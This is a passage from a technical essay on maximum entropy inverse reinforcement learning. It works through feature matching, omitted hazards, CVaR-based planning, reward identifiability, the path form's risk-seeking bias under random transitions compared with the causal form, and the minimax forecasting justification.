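Suppose a building has two doors, each opening onto its own copy of the three routes, and the demonstrator uses both doors equally often. From the north door it always takes the clean route, and from the south door it crosses an average of 0.8 red cells. Its overall average is 0.4. Because the two sets of routes are identical, the learner crosses an average of 0.4 red cells from either door. If each red cell gives a reward of −10, both agents average −4 across the two doors. If the learner later starts only at the north door, it still averages −4, while the demonstrator averages 0 from there.

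The problem is worse from a start that the demonstrator never used, because there are no counts to match. On the nine-cell grid, the weights (0, −0.69) and (−1, −1.69) for white and red fit any set of shortest paths from the top left equally well. If the learner instead starts at the top right, it can take a shortcut through one red cell or an all-white detour. The path form takes the shortcut a third of the time under the first weights and 96% of the time under the second. The demonstrations don't determine which weights are right, and the difference matters a great deal if red is as bad as it might be.

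### Hazards missing from the feature list

Let $h$ be the expected count of some hazard that the designer left out of the features, and let $c$ be its true weight. A learner that matches all the listed features then differs from the demonstrator in expected return by

$$c\,\big(h(\pi) - h(\pi_E)\big)$$

The fitting procedure does not keep this small. Suppose the two-red route also runs past an open stairwell, with a penalty of 100 per pass, and "near a stairwell" isn't on the feature list. The demonstrator never passes the stairwell, but the learner does on 8.2% of trips, for an average penalty of 8.2 per trip.

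Omitted features are a problem for any method that relies on features, but entropy maximisation adds another. Ziebart and colleagues justify the maximum entropy distribution by arguing that it adds no preference between paths beyond what matching the features implies. That is sensible if the feature list is complete, but if it isn't, the demonstrator's avoidance of the stairwell is an extra preference that the method is designed to leave out. Behaviour cloning would have kept the robot away from the stairwell on this floor.

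### Handing the reward to a planner

The guarantee covers the random policy but not an ordinary planner that optimises the fitted weights.

A demonstrator chooses between two corridors, left and right, each with its own feature, and goes left on six of ten observed trips. The fitted weights favour left by log(6/4), about 0.41, so the stochastic policy goes left 60% of the time. A planner that maximises reward under the same weights goes left every time.

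Now suppose the reward is 10 lower in one corridor than in the other. If the right corridor is the worse one, the demonstrator and the random policy both average −4, and the planner averages 0. But a demonstrator that goes right 60% of the time because the left corridor is worse will still go left on six or more of ten trips about one time in six. If it goes left on exactly six, the demonstrator's true average is −4, the random policy's is −6 and the planner's is −10.

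The planner can outperform the demonstrator, which the matching policy by design can't do, but it relies entirely on the sign of one estimated difference. Whether that is wise depends on how uncertain the estimate is and what happens if it is wrong.

### Why the mean reward hides the tail

A planner could take account of uncertainty by considering many candidate rewards. Suppose it has a posterior over the weights and looks for the policy with the highest return on average over that posterior. Because the return is linear in the weights,

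$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[w\cdot\mu(\pi)\big] = \mathbb{E}[w]\cdot\mu(\pi)$$

The right-hand side contains only the mean weights, so a planner that maximises the average return chooses the same policy as one that treats the posterior mean reward as certain.

For example, a shortcut costs 1 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1, and a detour always costs 12.

| | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
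| Return if the shortcut is safe (probability 0.9) | −1 | −12 |
| Return if the shortcut is dangerous (probability 0.1) | −100 | −12 |
| Average return | −10.9 | −12 |
| CVaR at 0.9 (worst tenth) | −100 | −12 |

On average, the shortcut is better by 1.1. The difference would be the same if the shortcut always cost 10.9, although most people would regard the two situations very differently.

Under CVaR, no single set of weights can replace the posterior when the planner compares policies, because each policy has its own worst cases. The worst tenth of the posterior for the shortcut is the part where the shortcut is dangerous, while for a policy that uses some other doubtful road, it would be the part where that road is dangerous. The planner therefore has to keep the individual candidate sets of weights.

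Brown and colleagues maximise a weighted blend of the average and the CVaR, so a designer can choose how much each counts. With the worst tenth as the tail, the detour scores higher in this example unless the average gets more than 98.8% of the weight, because the other route is only 1.1 better on average but 88 worse in the tail.

One test of the blend uses a factory machine that passes through four states as it ages. In each state, the operator either replaces parts or does nothing. Doing nothing has a low expected cost but a long tail of very high costs, and the tail lengthens as the machine ages. The test uses no demonstrations, only 2,000 reward functions drawn from a prior distribution over costs. The policy that is optimal for the mean reward never replaces parts. The policy with the best CVaR at level 0.99 sometimes replaces them in the second and third states and always in the fourth.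 Intermediate blends had a slightly lower average return than the mean-optimal policy but a much better tail.

A cautious policy may randomize to hedge against uncertainty about the reward. Suppose crossing one of two bridges gives a reward of −10 and crossing the other gives 0, and each is equally likely to be the bad one. A policy that always uses the left bridge has an expected return of either −10 or 0. A policy that tosses a coin at each crossing has an expected return of −5 in both cases, so the CVaR of its expected return is −5 at every level. A single crossing is no safer, since it still returns −10 half the time. Randomizing replaces the risk of not knowing the reward with the risk of the coin toss, which helps someone who will cross many times and can accept the average.

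A maximum entropy policy also randomises and can hedge by accident in the same way, but its probabilities depend only on the fitted returns. With fitted returns of −10.9 for the shortcut and −12 for the detour, the path form takes the shortcut 75% of the time, whether −10.9 is a certain return or the average of a 90% chance of −1 and a 10% chance of −100.

### A single set of weights

Maximum entropy IRL cannot represent the choice between a slightly better average and a much better tail, because it ends with one vector of weights, which assigns a single value to the shortcut. A posterior containing only that vector has no spread, so its average and its CVaR are equal at every level.

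Brown and colleagues also compare maximum entropy IRL with their own method on a red and white grid, and they call maximum entropy IRL "completely risk-neutral". That describes the policy fairly, since nothing in the method penalises spread in outcomes, but it overstates how much the method accounts for uncertainty about the reward. A risk-neutral agent averages over all the candidate rewards, including the disastrous ones, whereas maximum entropy IRL keeps only the weights that make the demonstrations most probable or, with a penalty for large weights, the peak of a posterior.

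An agent that plans with only the most probable cost can accept a gamble that a risk-neutral agent would refuse, because the most probable cost can be far below the mean. In the worked case, the shortcut's most probable cost is 1 and its mean cost is 10.9. If the detour cost 5 instead of 12, a risk-neutral agent would take the detour, because 5 is less than 10.9. An agent using this point estimate would take the shortcut, because 1 is less than 5.

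The same model of the demonstrator could be used to infer a posterior over rewards, as Bayesian IRL does. Gleave and Toyer note that this posterior gives some probability to every compatible reward that the prior allows. They explain that engineers often settle for a point estimate because, as of 2022, researchers had shown Bayesian IRL working only in fairly simple environments, while methods built on maximum entropy IRL had scaled to high-dimensional control tasks. Brown and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the computation required, since sampling from a posterior typically means solving a full planning problem many times.

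### What more data would settle

More demonstrations help only if they contain the missing information. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much a perfectly observed policy reveals when the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus of $\lambda$ times the entropy of its choices. This is the kind of demonstrator that the causal form assumes. Let $T(s'|s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Then the rewards that explain a policy $\pi$ are exactly those of the form

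$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

where $v$ is any function of the state at all. It turns out to be the demonstrator's soft value function. With nine states and four actions, a reward that can differ for every state and action consists of 36 numbers. The policy fixes 27 of them, and the other nine remain free.

The freedom exists because a choice reveals only the sum of what the agent gets now and what it expects later. Suppose an agent can take job A, after which everything ends, or job B, which leads one step later to a payment $x$. With $\lambda = 1$, the log-odds of choosing B are

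$$r_B - r_A + \gamma x$$

An observer sees an agent with $\gamma = 0.5$ choose job B with log-odds of 1. The jobs may pay the same, with B leading to a later payment $x$ of 2. B may instead pay 1 more, with $x = 0$, or 9 less, with $x = 20$. All three explanations predict the same choices until someone moves the agent to a place where B leads to no later payment. There, the agent would be indifferent under the first explanation, still prefer B under the second, and avoid B under the third.

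A second demonstrator with the same reward and a different discount factor resolves this. If an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ has log-odds of 1.8, subtracting the two equations gives $0.4x = 0.8$, so $x$ is 2 and the jobs pay the same. Cao and colleagues prove that such a pair, or a pair in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a simple interpretation of "sufficiently different" in terms of potential shaping. Identification fails if shaping the reward with one set of potentials in the first environment and another set in the second can produce the same altered reward.

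In the nine-cell grid, if the demonstrator can move only right or down, every move brings it one step closer to the exit. Subtracting 1 from the reward of every coloured cell is then potential shaping, with each cell's distance from the exit as its potential, and cannot be detected from any amount of data. The detour from the top right starts with a move to the left. Once such moves are possible, the subtraction is no longer shaping, and it changes which route is better. Demonstrations on a floor that allows all four moves could therefore separate the two sets of weights.

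A deadline can replace a second environment because the demonstrator then faces the same cell with different numbers of steps left. Cao and colleagues show that in some deterministic worlds, a fixed number of steps is enough to determine a time-independent reward up to a constant, provided the reward for finishing is known. This holds if the agent can stay put in its starting state, can reach every other state within $d$ moves, and has at least $d + 1$ steps. On the nine-cell grid, an agent at the top left can stay put by walking into the wall and can reach every cell within four moves, so five steps are enough.

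These results require the observer to know the policy exactly, along with the transition probabilities, the discount factors and $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is unknown, the scale of the reward is unknown too, and so is the severity of any harm. Small errors can also lead to much larger ones. In the job example, discount factors of 0.5 and 0.51 would in principle be enough to determine $x$, but an error of 0.01 in either agent's log-odds would shift the estimate of $x$ by 1.

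Even perfect precision cannot identify the reward in states that the demonstrator cannot reach. Cao and colleagues prove this for finite state spaces, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general spaces, including continuous ones. For a fixed starting distribution and fixed transitions, the reward is identifiable only up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes where the demonstrator never goes.

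### What demonstrators reveal by their mistakes

An imperfect demonstrator can be more informative than a perfect one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) classifies data sources by which changes to the reward would leave the data unchanged. An optimal demonstrator visits only the states on its best paths. In other states, the reward can take almost any value that doesn't make leaving those paths worthwhile. A demonstrator that maximises causal entropy sometimes takes every action, so unlimited data cover every state it can reach.

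If the model of the demonstrator is correct, the data are unlimited and the environment stays the same, every reward compatible with the demonstrations leads to the same optimal actions in all the states the demonstrator can reach. Planning with the fitted reward is then safe, even if its values are far from the true ones. Skalse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for most of the data sources they study, as long as the policy stays in the environment where the data came from.

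Demonstrations reveal the size of a severe penalty mainly through very rare mistakes. On the three routes, a demonstrator that follows the path form with a red weight of −10 touches red about once in 22,000 trips. At −20 it does so about once in 485 million. A thousand clean trips are therefore only 1.05 times as likely under −20 as under −10. Ten clean trips already make a weight of −1 look implausible, since they would occur less than 2% of the time under that weight. So a modest data set can establish that a demonstrator avoids red, but it reveals hardly anything about how large the penalty is once it is severe. A planner on a new floor needs to know that size to choose between crossing one red cell and taking a detour of 12 white ones.

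When the environment changes, the ambiguity returns, even with unlimited data. Suppose that one move in ten from a wet cell slips, and that the reward may depend on where the agent lands. If a safe landing is worth 0 and a slip is worth −20, the average is −2. If both outcomes are worth −2, the average is also −2. A demonstrator that cares about expected return behaves identically under both rewards. But if the floor gets wetter and half the moves slip, the first reward averages −10 per move and the second still averages −2. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward compatible with the demonstrations can take any expected values for the state-action pairs whose transitions have changed. This source of ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action, as Brown and colleagues assume.

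Other kinds of data can reveal more about the reward than demonstrations do. Skalse and colleagues show that if people compare every pair of possible path fragments, and err in a precisely known way, their answers determine the reward of every possible move. This removes the ambiguity from shaping, because a person can compare a single move with doing nothing. Noisy answers reveal more than perfect ones. If someone prefers A to B 60% of the time, the learner can estimate roughly how large the difference is, whereas answers without errors show only which option is better. The result assumes that each pair comes up many times and that the error model is right, neither of which is likely with real people. But one comparison between "one white cell and one red" and "six white cells" would give the learner at the top right more information than any number of perfect demonstrations from the top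 left.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

Matching averages is also only as good as the demonstrators. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study the case where several demonstrators fall short of the best behaviour by different amounts. They compare maximum entropy IRL with a method that keeps a set of rewards instead of one.

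For each demonstrator, a designer declares an upper bound on how far its expected return falls below the best possible. A reward is feasible if every demonstrator's shortfall under that reward is within its bound. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the feasible set, and shrinks it exactly when some remaining reward would give the new demonstrator a shortfall larger than its bound. Kim and colleagues prove that the set can shrink towards the rewards that make the truly optimal behaviour optimal, even without a near-optimal demonstrator, provided that the demonstrators' different failings rule out enough of the wrong rewards.

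Their result on maximum entropy IRL uses a single choice between a right and a wrong action. One good demonstrator nearly always chooses the right action, with a tight bound on its shortfall. Several bad demonstrators always choose the wrong action, with bounds too loose to exclude any reward. Suppose the good demonstrator is right 90% of the time, with a bound of 0.1, and there are two bad ones. Rewards are scaled so that the two actions' values sum to 1. Under every reward in the feasible set, the wrong action's value is then at most 0.11 above the right one's. If maximum entropy IRL treats all three demonstrators as equally reliable, the right action is chosen 30% of the time on average, and the learned reward gives the wrong action a value 0.85 higher.

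Kim and colleagues prove that this can happen no matter how good the good demonstrator is. For any margin below 1, enough bad demonstrators make every maximum entropy fit favour the wrong action by at least that margin. This holds even if the modeller assigns lower reliability to demonstrators with looser bounds, as long as every reliability is above zero and fixed in advance. The proof doesn't cover methods that estimate each demonstrator's reliability from the data.

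The equal-return guarantee still holds here. When two of the three demonstrators are bad, the maximum entropy policy chooses the right action 30% of the time, which matches the demonstrators' average. If the right action is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, the policy and the demonstrators both average 0.3. A planner that optimises the fitted reward always chooses the wrong action and gets 0.

The comparison makes the feasible set look slightly better than it is, because it uses the declared bounds directly, and in practice a designer may not know them. The set also always contains a reward that values every action equally, which the measure in the theorems counts as a perfect recovery because the optimal behaviour has no shortfall under it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such rewards are useless and propose picking the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a clearly worse baseline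 policy, with uniformly random behaviour as the fallback baseline. In the example with two bad demonstrators, random behaviour is right half the time, which is better than the demonstrators' average. With that baseline, the rule picks a reward that rates the wrong action 0.11 higher, and a planner would again choose wrongly every time. The planner would choose correctly if the baseline were a policy that always took the wrong action.

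Unlike a single fitted reward, a feasible set retains the disastrous candidates. However, it assigns them no probabilities, so a planner can guard against the worst one but can't compute a CVaR. If the set contains shortcut costs of both 1 and 100, a worst-case planner takes the detour, which costs 12, even when the chance that the shortcut costs 100 is one in a million.

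## How chance in the environment turns the original method towards risk

The maximum entropy policies described so far were for worlds where every move has its intended effect. When actions have random results, the path form and the causal form no longer give the same policy. The causal form is risk-neutral about outcomes, but the path form favours gambles.

Suppose an agent can take a sure option that pays 0, or a gamble that pays +5 with probability 0.1 and −5 with probability 0.9. The gamble loses 4 on average. With a reward weight of 1 on money, an agent that follows the path form takes the gamble about 94% of the time, while one that follows the causal form takes it about 2% of the time.

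### The approximation in the 2008 paper

To extend their formula to random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues imagined drawing in advance the result of every action the agent might take. Given such a draw $o$, the world is deterministic and the usual exponential formula applies. Averaging over the draws gives

$$P(\tau) = \sum_o P(o)\,\frac{e^{\,w\cdot\phi(\tau)}}{Z(w,o)}$$

where the sum includes only the draws under which path $\tau$ is possible.

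If the gamble is going to win, the partition function is $1 + e^5 \approx 149.4$ and the agent gambles 99.3% of the time. If it is going to lose, the partition function is $1 + e^{-5} \approx 1.007$ and the agent gambles 0.7% of the time. Overall, the agent gambles 10.5% of the time and wins 94% of its gambles. A real agent could do this only by knowing the result before choosing, so even the exact formula describes an agent with that knowledge.

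Summing over all the draws is usually intractable. Ziebart and colleagues therefore assumed that random transitions have a limited effect on behaviour and that the partition function is the same for every draw. This gives an approximation that a computer can handle:

$$P(\tau) \approx \frac{e^{\,w\cdot\phi(\tau)}}{Z(w)}\prod_t T(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$$

In the gamble, the two partition functions differ by a factor of 148, so the assumption fails badly. The approximation multiplies each path's exponentiated return by the probability of the chance outcomes along it. The sure option has a weight of 1, winning the gamble has a weight of $0.1e^5 \approx 14.84$, and losing it has a weight of $0.9e^{-5} \approx 0.006$. The gamble's share of the total is therefore 14.85/15.85, or 94%.

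The backward pass performs the same calculation one step at a time. It averages exponentiated values over the possible next states, so in terms of soft values, and without discounting, an action is worth

$$Q_{\text{path}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,e^{V(s')}$$

A large win with probability $p$ is therefore worth roughly the win minus $\log(1/p)$. The gamble is worth 5 − 2.30 = 2.70, although its average reward is −4. The size of the loss hardly matters. If the loss were 5,000 instead of 5, the agent would still gamble 94% of the time. It would also accept a one-in-a-million chance of winning 20 on 99.8% of occasions, however much it stood to lose otherwise.

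The assumption of a limited effect is reasonable when the stakes are small. The table shows how often each form takes the gamble at different weights on money.

| Weight on money | Path form | Causal form |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41.5% | 40.1% |
| 1 | 93.7% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 99.95% | 0.03% |

In a deterministic world, scaling up the weights moves a maximum entropy policy towards the optimal one, but here it moves the path form towards always choosing the worse option.

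### Misreading a cautious demonstrator

The bias also affects the rewards that a learner infers. Suppose the demonstrator gambles 1.8% of the time, as the causal form predicts for a weight of 1. Under the path form with weight $w$, the odds of gambling are

$$0.1e^{5w} + 0.9e^{-5w}$$

These odds are never below 0.6, so the agent gambles at least 37.5% of the time at any weight. The demonstrated paths are most probable at a weight of about 0.21. There, the model's average payoff matches the demonstrator's −0.07, but only because about 48% of the gambles in the model win. In the real world, an agent following the resulting policy wins one gamble in ten and averages −1.50. The guarantee of equal returns fails even though the reward is linear in the feature and the model's average matches the demonstrator's exactly.

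The algorithm printed in the 2008 paper behaves differently because its forward pass uses the real transition probabilities. The learner's average payoff is always below the demonstrator's, so each training step raises the weight on money. Once the weight passes about 0.22, each increase makes the learner gamble more and lose more, which leads to another increase. The weight never stops rising, and the learner ends up gambling every time.

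Giving wins and losses separate weights makes a match possible, but the path form can produce a gambling rate of 1.8% only if winning has a value below −1.7. The learned weights would imply that the demonstrator dislikes winning, and a planner using them would turn down a free, certain win.

The exact passes that Snoswell and colleagues devised compute the path form correctly, but they do not remove its optimism.

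### Counting only the agent's own randomness

The same research group soon replaced the approximation. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, proposed maximising the entropy of the path distribution relative to the one that the transition probabilities alone would produce. Their recursion averages over next states inside the exponent, so one lucky result no longer dominates. (The printed version omits a logarithm.)

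This change requires both relative entropy and a learner that keeps the transitions at their true probabilities and varies only the policy. If the learner may choose any distribution over paths, maximising entropy relative to the transitions gives the path form again.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey developed the general principle for situations where information arrives step by step in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. Their 2013 paper, *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes*, describes it as estimating an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. In IRL, the unknown process is the demonstrator's policy and the known one is the environment.

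Causal entropy is the expected total of the entropies of the agent's choices, given what it knows when it makes each choice:

$$H(A\,\|\,S) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t \gamma^t\log\pi_t(a_t|s_t)\Big]$$

Gleave and Toyer show how it relates to the entropy of whole paths. The probability of a path from a fixed start is the product of its transition probabilities and its action probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging gives, without discounting,

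$$H(\text{path}) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t\log T(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)\Big]}_{\text{transition entropy}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t\log\pi_t(a_t|s_t)\Big]}_{\text{causal entropy}}$$

An agent that maximises path entropy gets credit for the environment's randomness as well as its own. Suppose one button opens a particular door, another opens one of two other doors at random, and all rewards are zero. Path entropy is highest when the agent presses the random button two thirds of the time, because all three paths are then equally likely. Causal entropy is highest when it presses each button half the time.

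Gleave and Toyer warn that maximising path entropy biases an agent towards actions with uncertain results. That is true, but transition entropy explains little of the path form's bias towards gambling, which comes mostly from averaging exponentiated rewards. The gamble's transition entropy is only 0.33 nats. Adding it to the causal form's objective would raise the gambling rate from 1.8% to 2.5%, far below the path form's 94%.

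The ordinary conditional entropy of the actions given the states would not work either, because it conditions on states that the agent reaches only after choosing. In the gamble, the final state always reveals which option the agent took, so the conditional entropy is zero however randomly the agent chooses.

### The soft Bellman equations

The causal form picks the policy with the highest causal entropy among those whose feature counts match the demonstrator's. As in the deterministic derivation, the multipliers for the matching constraints become reward weights. For fixed weights, the agent maximises its expected return plus its causal entropy.

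We can find the best policy by working backward in time. Let $V_{t+1}(s')$ be the highest total of reward and entropy that the agent can expect from state $s'$ onward. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ is then worth

$$Q_t(s,a) = w\cdot\phi(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s')$$

apart from the entropy of the current choice. The agent chooses its action probabilities to maximise

$$\sum_a\pi_t(a|s)\big(Q_t(s,a) - \log\pi_t(a|s)\big)$$

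subject to the probabilities summing to 1. With a multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q_t(s,a) - \log\pi_t(a|s) - 1 + \lambda = 0$$

so each action's probability is proportional to $e^{Q_t(s,a)}$. The objective is concave in the probabilities, so this solution is a maximum. Substituting it back gives the other two equations:

$$V_t(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q_t(s,a)}, \qquad \pi_t(a|s) = e^{\,Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)}$$

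At the last step there is no future value, so $Q$ equals the reward. Researchers call these the soft Bellman equations. Like the backward pass, they use the logarithm of a sum of exponentials over actions, but they take a plain average over the environment's outcomes.

A computer learns the weights by the same gradient steps as before, solving these equations at each step. It computes the learner's counts by running the learner's policy through the real transition probabilities. If these counts match the demonstrated ones, the agent can actually achieve them, so the guarantee of equal expected return also holds in a random world.

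For the original gamble, $Q$ is 0 for the sure option and −4 for the gamble, so the agent gambles 1.8% of the time. If the gamble is fair, paying +5 or −5 with equal probability, both options have a $Q$ of 0 and the agent takes each half the time, as it also does with stakes of 5,000. This is exact outcome risk-neutrality, because the possible results affect the choice only through their average value. The path form, by contrast, takes the fair gamble 98.7% of the time at stakes of 5.

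That value, however, includes future entropy as well as future reward, and the modelled agent is risk-neutral about their sum. A room with four equally good exits is worth $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ more than a room with one such exit, so the agent would give up some reward to have more choices later.

Luck can still distort the causal form's estimates through the data. Suppose a demonstrator takes the original gamble twice in 100 trials. There is a 19% chance that at least one of the two gambles wins, which makes the demonstrator's average payoff zero or higher. With any finite weight, the causal policy gambles with some positive probability, so its average payoff is negative and cannot match the demonstrated average. A learner that fits only the action probabilities would be unaffected by this luck and would estimate a weight of 0.97.

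Gleave and Toyer prove that matching counts is equivalent to maximising likelihood, assuming that the transitions in the demonstrations follow the true probabilities. They consider this a reasonable approximation for large data sets. Ziebart and colleagues had already noted in 2008 that a learner who knows the transition probabilities can remove the noise that chance transitions add to the estimated counts.

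### RiskyPath

RiskyPath is the standard illustration of the path form's bias. Gleave and Toyer simplified it from an example in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010). An agent can take a sure two-step route to a goal or try a one-step shortcut, which leads to the goal half the time and to a bad state the other half. The goal has a reward of 1 and the bad state a reward of −100.

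Under the path form, a path that needs a lucky transition of probability ½ is penalised by only $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Gleave and Toyer conclude that the path form would favour the shortcut when the discount factor is small enough, although the sure route always has the higher expected return. If the goal pays once, on arrival, and rewards on the first step are undiscounted, the threshold is about 0.31.

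The problem is worse than that threshold suggests. With no discounting, the sure route scores $e$ and the shortcut scores just over $e/2$, so the agent still takes the shortcut one time in three. Its expected return is −15.8, compared with 1 for always taking the sure route. Under the causal form, the shortcut has a value of −49.5 and the agent almost never takes it.

If the goal gives a reward of 1 at every step after arrival, reaching it one step sooner adds one extra reward. This is worth more than the loss of 0.69 at any discount factor, so the agent takes the shortcut 58% of the time. In both versions, lowering the bad state's reward from −100 to −1,000,000 makes no noticeable difference.

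The path form goes wrong because it can give a path a higher probability than any policy could. If a path needs a transition that has probability $\epsilon$, no policy can give the path a probability above $\epsilon$, but the probability under the path form approaches 1 as the path's return grows.

### The same optimism in control as inference

The same formula appears in research that treats planning as statistical inference. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds a yes-or-no variable to each time step for whether the step was "optimal". The probability of a yes is $e^r$, so rewards must be zero or less. To choose actions, a computer assumes every answer was yes and infers which actions the agent probably took.

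Subtracting 5 from every payoff puts the gamble in this form. The probability of success is then $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, for the sure option, 1 for a winning gamble and $e^{-10}$ for a losing one. If the agent initially chooses by tossing a coin, learning that it succeeded raises the probability that it gambled from 50% to 94%.

But learning of the success also raises the probability that the gamble won, from 10% to 99.96%. If a stranger suddenly becomes rich, it may be reasonable to suspect that they won the lottery, but that is not a reason to buy a ticket. The inferred policy is good only if the agent can count on the gamble winning, and the chance of that is still 10% when the agent acts.

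Levine describes this as letting the agent influence the environment, subject to a penalty. In the gamble, raising the probability of a win to 99.96% brings the average payoff to almost 5. The penalty, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true odds, is 2.30. Subtracting it from the average payoff gives 2.70, the same value as in the path form.

Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, explain the bias through the variance of the return $R$. For small stakes,

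$$\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{R}\big] \approx \mathbb{E}[R] + \tfrac12\mathrm{Var}[R]$$

(The printed equation omits the logarithm and the factor of ½.) Maximising the likelihood of success therefore rewards spread, whereas a cautious agent would penalise it. The approximation overstates this bonus when stakes are high. For an even chance of winning or losing 5, half the variance is 12.5, but the actual bonus is 4.3.

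Levine's correction uses variational inference, which approximates a complicated distribution by the closest member of a simpler family. Here the family contains only path distributions with the true starting and transition probabilities, so only the policy can vary. Finding the closest member means maximising expected reward plus causal entropy, which leads back to the soft Bellman equations. This objective is also a lower bound on the log-likelihood of success. With the gamble's original payoffs, and leaving out a constant for the initial coin toss, the log-likelihood is 2.76 and the bound's highest value is 0.02, with credit for luck making up almost all of the difference.

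Eysenbach and Levine object that if a researcher has to maximise a lower bound to avoid bad behaviour, likelihood was probably the wrong objective. Levine had himself called the correction "a bit unsatisfying". The objection is a fair criticism of deriving control from inference, but it does not undermine causal IRL. That method starts from feature counts the agent can achieve under the real transitions, so its justification does not depend on the likelihood of success.

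Averaging exponentiated rewards is correct if $e^r$ is the probability of success and only success matters. The gamble then succeeds about 10% of the time and the sure option 0.7% of the time, so the agent should gamble. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) interpret rewards as log-probabilities of events in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, whose method can learn from examples of the desired final state instead of full demonstrations. They nevertheless call the usual calculation risk-seeking under random dynamics and consider the variational version more appropriate there.

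### Where the path form remains in use

Two influential methods for larger problems rely on deterministic transitions. One of them, Guided Cost Learning, uses the path form directly and weights each sampled path by its exponentiated reward divided by the probability of sampling it. If the transition probabilities are unknown, an engineer can divide only by the policy's action probabilities, and paths that earned high reward by chance then dominate the average.

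If a sampling policy takes the original gamble half the time, 1,000 samples will contain about 50 wins, 450 losses and 500 sure payoffs. The 50 wins receive about 94% of the total weight, because each has a factor of $e^5$. The learner then adjusts its reward as though most of its behaviour consisted of winning gambles.

Adversarial IRL is less directly affected. Gleave and Toyer show that its policy maximises the learned reward plus the entropy of its actions, which is the causal objective when the policy trains in the real environment. But many of the method's main theoretical results, including those on recovering the reward, require deterministic transitions. Random transitions therefore weaken the case for using its learned reward elsewhere, even if the policy doesn't seek risk.

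The path form's treatment of chance is harmless in several situations:

- The transitions are deterministic. A random starting state does no harm if the modeller computes a separate partition function for each start. Otherwise, the model makes favourable starts too likely.
- The possible results of each action have nearly equal soft values. A slip between two equally good cells has no effect on the choice.
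- Chance affects every action in the same way. If a storm adds or subtracts 5 whatever the agent does, every action's score changes by the same factor and the probabilities stay the same.

The Pittsburgh taxi study met the first condition because its road network was deterministic. The researchers replaced drivers' uncertain travel times with expected times, which they included in the cost of each road. This removes the path form's bias towards gambles, but it also removes the information needed to recognise a driver's caution. If a driver chooses a slower road because its travel time is reliable, the model can explain the choice only as a preference for some other feature of that road.

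## In what sense maximising entropy is robust

Maximum entropy IRL keeps only one set of reward weights, but according to several theorems, maximising entropy is robust in the sense that it gives the best guaranteed result against an opponent who picks the worst case from some set. Whether that helps when demonstrations are ambiguous depends on what the opponent may pick and how the theorem measures loss.

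### Forecasting against an opponent

The oldest of these results concerns prediction. A forecaster gives each outcome $x$ a probability $q(x)$ and loses $-\log q(x)$ when $x$ occurs. This log loss is zero if the forecaster was certain of the outcome and infinite if the forecaster had ruled it out. The forecaster knows some averages of the true distribution, and an opponent chooses the truth from all the distributions with those averages. In *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, Grünwald and Dawid (2004) show that the maximum entropy distribution has the lowest worst-case expected loss of any forecast. They credit the result to Topsøe, who published it in 1979.

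The three-route example, with its average of 0.4 red cells per trip, shows why. The maximum entropy forecast gives the routes with 0, 1 and 2 red cells probabilities of 68.2%, 23.6% and 8.2%. Its losses on these routes are 0.38, 1.44 and 2.50 nats. They rise in equal steps of 1.06 because the logarithm of the forecast probability is linear in the number of red cells. The expected loss therefore depends only on the average number of red cells, and equals 0.383 + 1.06 × 0.4 = 0.807 nats for every true mix of routes the opponent can choose. The table compares this forecast with two others.

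| True mix (0, 1, 2 red) | Maximum entropy forecast | Forecast of 60/40/0 | Forecast of 70/20/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40/0 | 0.807 | 0.673 | 0.858 |
| 68.2/23.6/8.2 | 0.807 | infinite | 0.812 |
| 80/0/20 | 0.807 | infinite | 0.746 |

No forecast can guarantee an average loss below 0.807, because if the truth is the maximum entropy mix, even a forecaster who knows it loses 0.807 on average, and any other forecast loses more. The guarantee depends on having the right average number of red cells per trip. If the true average were one, the loss would be 1.44.

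Eysenbach and Levine state a version for conditional forecasts, which they credit to Grünwald and Dawid and to Ziebart's group. In IRL, the forecaster predicts each action from the state the agent is in. The loss at each step is $V_t(s) - Q_t(s,a)$, by the soft Bellman equations, and $Q_t$ contains the average soft value of the next state. Added up along a path, the soft values cancel on average except for the first. Without discounting, the expected total loss is

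$$V_0(s_0) - w\cdot\mu(\pi)$$

which is the same for every policy $\pi$ with the demonstrated feature counts. So the causal form is the safest way to predict a demonstrator about whom we know only the feature counts. Gleave and Toyer cite the forecasting game as a formal justification for the maximum entropy principle.

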